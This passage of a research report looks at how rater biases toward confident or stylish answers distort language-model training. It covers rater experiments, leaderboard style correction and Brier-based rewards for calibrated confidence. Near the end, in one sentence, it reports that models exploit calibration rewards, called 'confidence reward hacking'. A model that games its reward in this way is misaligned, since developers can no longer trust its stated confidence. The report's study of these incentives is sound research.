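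Dandekar and colleagues put this into the Bradley–Terry formula by changing what the scores measure. Each action in a clip is compared with what the car would do on average in the same situation if it drove as the rater expects. The clip's score is the sum of how much better each action is than that average. Later actions may count for less, and the difference between two clips' scores is multiplied by a number that sets how closely the rater's choices follow it. Under this formula, a rater who is wrong about how the car drives will give misleading preferences, even if they pay attention and want the right outcome.

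Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people through Prolific and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group first saw a video of the car obeying traffic laws and overtaking safely, another saw a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other left more room for error.

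After excluding people who failed the quality checks and balancing the groups, the researchers analysed 46 people per group. Those who had seen the car crash preferred the cautious clips more than those who had seen it drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If no scores were tied, a random person from the crash group would lean more towards caution than a random person from the good-driving group about 65% of the time.

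Neither video group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The researchers used only choices that participants said they were extremely confident about, so the result may not apply to less confident raters. The video groups also had to write about the skills the car still needed, which may have hinted at the study's purpose.

In a separate simulation, Dandekar and colleagues found that accurate beliefs about an agent don't always lead to better training. The agent learned to cross a grid with cliffs while sometimes moving at random. When half of its moves were random, preferences based on the correct rate of random moves gave an average score of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for preferences that assumed perfect control. When only a tenth were random, assuming perfect control worked better, with a score of 3.1 against 1.5.

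Nobody seems to have repeated the video experiment with written answers. If the effect carries over, a rater who has just seen a chatbot invent a source might welcome "I am not sure" in its next answer, while one who has watched it solve a hard problem might find the same words annoying. Contractors who read hundreds of answers probably know a model's typical mistakes better than someone who uses a chatbot once a week, so they would have more reason to value a hedge. But raters also see answers from several unnamed models, and what they learned about an older model may not apply to the one they are now helping to train.

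## How can raters be led to reward correctness?

Developers can change what raters do, adjust the ratings afterwards, or train on rewards computed from known answers. Raters become moderately more accurate when they see sources or get practice at checking. Rewards that combine correctness with stated confidence have improved calibration far more, but only on questions with known answers.

### Asking for justified uncertainty

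The easiest remedy is to change the instructions raters receive. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) proposes that developers ask raters whether an answer is clear about its uncertainty, and train them to mark down claims made without good grounds. The paper is philosophical and doesn't test the proposal. The closest thing to a test is OpenAI's instruction to reward humility, which Ouyang and colleagues suspected made InstructGPT hedge too much.

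A rater who can't check an answer usually can't tell whether a hedge is justified, and may reward all hedges alike. Instructions to raters should work better when the rater can see what information the model lacks. In one of DeVilling's examples, a chatbot without access to a clock gives the exact time in Tokyo. A rater can see that the model was guessing without knowing the time there.

Other cases are harder to judge. DeVilling also objects to a chatbot that, without access to any shipping records, says a package should arrive in three to five business days, "based on typical shipping times". But another rater could reasonably call the answer justified because it gives its basis and a range. Developers would need many worked examples to get raters to judge such cases consistently.

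### Scoring correctness separately

A developer can also ask about correctness and overall quality separately. Hosking and colleagues had crowdworkers mark 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, such as false statements, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. Different crowdworkers rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used the errors to predict the overall ratings.

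Refusals lowered the overall ratings most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text lowered them much less. A developer who collects only an overall rating therefore learns little about factual errors. Collecting separate marks for these errors lets the developer decide how heavily to count them.

But separate marks are accurate only if raters check the answers well. The crowdworkers agreed with one another less about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), which are easy to spot. They also missed more errors in assertive answers, even though they were asked specifically about facts. A developer could try having a model restate an answer's claims in plain sentences, to remove the tone before fact-checkers see them. But the model could change the claims, and Hosking and colleagues didn't test this approach.

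### Checking sources before rating

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested whether help with research makes raters more accurate. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, which careful raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. Crowdworkers who judged individual sentences and could search the web were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker the researchers built.

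The AI did worse than people on the 280 sentences it was least confident about, so the researchers tried giving raters different parts of its work on these sentences. Without help, raters were right 69.3% of the time. Search results and quotations from web pages raised this to 73.3%, the only significant improvement among the nine kinds of help tested.

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict along with its search results and quotations helped when the verdict was right, but they did worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations gained about 8 percentage points when the verdict was right and lost nothing when it was wrong, apparently because they used the evidence to make up their own minds.

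The most accurate method overall used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and otherwise used a majority vote of raters who had seen the evidence. It was right 91.3% of the time.

Practice improved accuracy more than evidence did. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made these raters less accurate. They also slowed from 25 sentences an hour in the first experiment to about 13 across the later ones, so some of the improvement may have come from taking more time. At the slower speed, checking a ten-sentence answer would take about 45 minutes.

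Jain and colleagues didn't measure whether better-informed raters cared less about tone, but the invented rater from the start of this report gives a rough idea. Suppose that raters either know whether a sentence is accurate or guess with even odds. Their accuracy of 69.3% without the evidence then means they know about 39% of the time, and 73.3% with it means they know about 47% of the time. If the invented rater could identify the correct answer at those same rates, they would choose it over a wrong answer that displays open-mindedness about 50% of the time without the evidence and 52% with it. Better evidence helps this rater, but they would still decide many comparisons by the display.

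Hiring experts is more expensive, and experts respond to style too. In MultiPref, experts were only slightly less drawn to long answers than non-experts. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and found a worrying bias in how they treated factual errors. Giving raters practice at checking facts may be a better use of money than hiring for credentials, but it would take a direct comparison to know.

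### Removing style from leaderboard rankings

People who vote on Chatbot Arena for fun are unlikely to spend 45 minutes on an answer. The site's operators instead estimate how much style affects the votes and adjust the rankings for it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method, which adds style terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length as the only style feature, it is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ × length difference)

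where σ is the same function as before, and γ is the weight that voters give to length. The length difference starts out as

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

and LMSYS then rescales it. Dividing by the total makes the measure proportional. A gap of 20 tokens, or word fragments, comes to 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520.

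The regression estimates γ and every model's strength together. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, γ accounts for that advantage, so the model strengths no longer include it. LMSYS also added terms for headings, lists and bold text. Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each kind of formatting. Between two equally strong models, a length advantage of one unit on the rescaled measure would raise the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%.

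Some ranks changed a good deal:

| Model | Original rank | Rank after style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

A year later, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) used a similar method for a leaderboard based on votes from users of its chat application. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing answer won only 20% of the time. Users also preferred answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. After the company controlled for length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

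Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) has since extended the method with *Sentiment Control*, which also adjusts for an answer's tone and number of emojis. A Gemini model classified the tone from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, whose answers were unusually enthusiastic, dropped in the adjusted ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

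The corrections need regular updating. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary formula in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026, it added corrections for two more biases in votes collected during ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

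None of these features measures hedging. An operator could easily add one that does, but the result might be misleading. In the data from Sadi and colleagues, hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, so voters who reject hedged answers are partly rejecting errors. A regression with no measure of correctness would attribute the whole effect to style. A model that was often wrong, and hedged when it was, would then rise in the rankings even though voters had good reason to mark it down. LMSYS acknowledges the same problem with length, since longer answers may also be better. To separate the effect of hedging from that of correctness, an operator would need answers that differ only in wording, or a sample that someone has checked for correctness.

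### Rewarding honest confidence

On questions with known answers, a developer can compute the reward without asking a rater. The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This encourages guessing, because a lucky guess scores as much as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" scores 0.

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty about confidence. It scores a stated probability against what actually happened, and the speaker does best on average by stating the true probability. The Brier score, which is the squared gap used earlier to compare the two stock advisers, is one such rule. Let p be the confidence the model states, and let y be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

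reward = 1 − (p − y)²

If the answer has a probability q of being right, the average reward is

q × [1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − q) × [1 − p²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

The model's stated confidence affects only the last term, which is smallest when p equals q. For answers that are right 60% of the time, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
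| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Honest hedging scores highest, but understating confidence by 10 points lowers the score by only 0.01, while claiming certainty lowers it by 0.16. The rule therefore discourages bluffing much more strongly than it encourages fine calibration.

Used alone, this reward has a loophole. A model could answer every question with nonsense, state 0% confidence and collect the full reward of 1. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by rewarding correctness as well:

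reward = y − (p − y)²

When the model states its confidence honestly, its average reward is q², where q is the answer's chance of being right. That average is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance, 0.64 for one with an 80% chance, and 0 for deliberate nonsense. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and honestly stating how likely that is.

Some proper scoring rules don't work here. Damani and colleagues point out that a logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident errors without limit, can favor wrong answers. If it replaced the Brier score in this formula, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, would score about −0.07 on average. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would score 0.

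The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other questions: accuracy | Other questions: calibration error |
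|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the combined reward removed nearly all of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the other questions, training for correctness alone made calibration worse, while the combined reward roughly halved the error. In a separate mathematics experiment, calibration error was 0.10 with the combined reward and 0.26 with correctness alone. A model first trained to imitate written analyses of uncertainty was even better calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped sharply.

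Several later papers vary the method. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a form of the Brier score directly to the words a model uses to state its confidence, without reinforcement learning. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. Models may still exploit such rewards. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports "confidence reward hacking" on practical datasets, so developers can't assume that a reward with good mathematical properties will work well in training.

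Unlike Leng and colleagues' corrections, these rewards depend on an answer key, so a fluent wrong answer gains nothing from having fooled a rater.

### Should a right answer lose marks for overconfidence?

DeVilling argues that reward functions should penalize overconfident claims even when they are correct, because anyone who asserts something implies that they have good enough grounds for it. A doctor who is 60% sure of a diagnosis but tells the patient "You definitely have X" has misled the patient about those grounds, even if the diagnosis happens to be right.

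Over many cases, the Brier reward discourages unwarranted confidence without ever penalizing a right answer for it. If the diagnosis is right, the doctor earns 1.00 for claiming certainty and only 0.84 for honestly saying 60%. But the doctor can't know in advance which diagnoses will be right. Compared with saying 60%, claiming certainty gains 0.16 in the 60% of cases where the diagnosis is right and loses 0.64 in the 40% where it is wrong, for an average loss of 0.16.

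Adding a penalty for confidence on right answers would make the model less honest, because it would learn to understate its confidence on everything. If a developer subtracts 0.2 × p from the Brier reward whenever the answer is right, where p is the model's stated confidence, the average reward is highest at p = 0.9q, where q is its actual chance of being right. A model with a 60% chance of being right then does best by saying 54%, and one that is certain of its answer, such as the date of a famous battle, does best by saying 90%.

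DeVilling's proposal works better if the evaluator can judge the grounds for a claim. If the evidence supports a confidence q of 60%, the evaluator can penalize the squared gap between q and the model's stated confidence p, whether or not the answer turns out to be right. This gives the model the same incentive as the Brier reward, since (p − q)² is the only part of the average Brier penalty that p affects. It could also work on questions without an answer key. DeVilling's example is the question of what caused the collapse of Bronze Age civilizations, where an evaluator who knows the research could mark down a flat statement that the Sea Peoples caused it. But the evaluator has to estimate q, and one who thinks modesty is always good will estimate it too low.

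The method in *SanSi* (2026) appears to do what DeVilling asks. A model assigns probabilities to a list of options and draws one. Its reward is 1 if the option is right and 0 if not, minus the probability it gave that option. A right answer earns 0.1 if the model gave it 90%, but 0.4 if the model gave it 60%.

This reward doesn't teach the model to understate its probabilities, because its answer is drawn from those same probabilities. Suppose option A is right 60% of the time and option B 40%, but the model gives them 90% and 10%. Drawing A earns 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 on average, and drawing B earns 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Training therefore moves probability from A to B until they reach 60% and 40%, where both earn zero on average. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) sets out the underlying result that, on average, this reward pushes the model in the same direction as the Brier score, but half as hard.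 If the model could instead choose an answer and then state any confidence separately, it would learn to state 0%.

Across three training runs, this reward gave an average accuracy of 71.7% and a calibration error of 0.076. Ordinary supervised training gave 72.0% and 0.093. The gain in calibration is small, perhaps because supervised training was already fairly well calibrated.

### Questions without an answer key

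Scoring rules require a way to check whether an answer is right, which exists for mathematics and trivia but not for most moral advice or for summaries of political disputes. Calibration learned on checkable questions might carry over to these, and the improvement on Damani and colleagues' other question sets is encouraging. But all of those questions also had answer keys, so the results provide little evidence about open-ended conversation.

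A model with well-calibrated confidence also has to convey it to the reader. DeVilling imagines a model that reports 70% confidence on 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right, but whose replies all read "The answer is X." The model is perfectly calibrated, but its wording will mislead readers. Its replies lack what DeVilling calls communicative humility, which means using wording that claims no more than the evidence supports. DeVilling suggests plain statements above 90% confidence, qualifiers such as "I'm not certain" between 60% and 80%, and a prominent warning below 60%.

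It also proposes measuring this with a ratio:

Φ = confidence of the wording / strength of the evidence

A value near 1 means the two match, and a much higher value means the answer is overstated. DeVilling admits that nobody yet has a good way to measure the strength of the evidence. The models in *Beyond Binary Rewards* partly avoid this problem by writing their confidence next to the answer. Readers may also accept a number more easily than a vague caveat, since van der Bles and colleagues found that numerical ranges damaged trust much less.

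The order of training also matters. If a developer teaches a model to state its confidence honestly and then trains it on ratings from people who dislike doubt, the later training could undo some of the benefit. The developer could guard against this by keeping questions with checkable answers in the final stage, or by hiding the model's stated confidence from raters.

Developers also should not penalize everything that sounds open-minded. Penalizing phrases such as "I can see why you would think so" would make models blunter but no more accurate, and participants in Isley and colleagues' experiment thought people would be more likely to listen to a receptive reply. A scoring rule leaves models free to acknowledge a user's view because it scores only the answer and the stated confidence.
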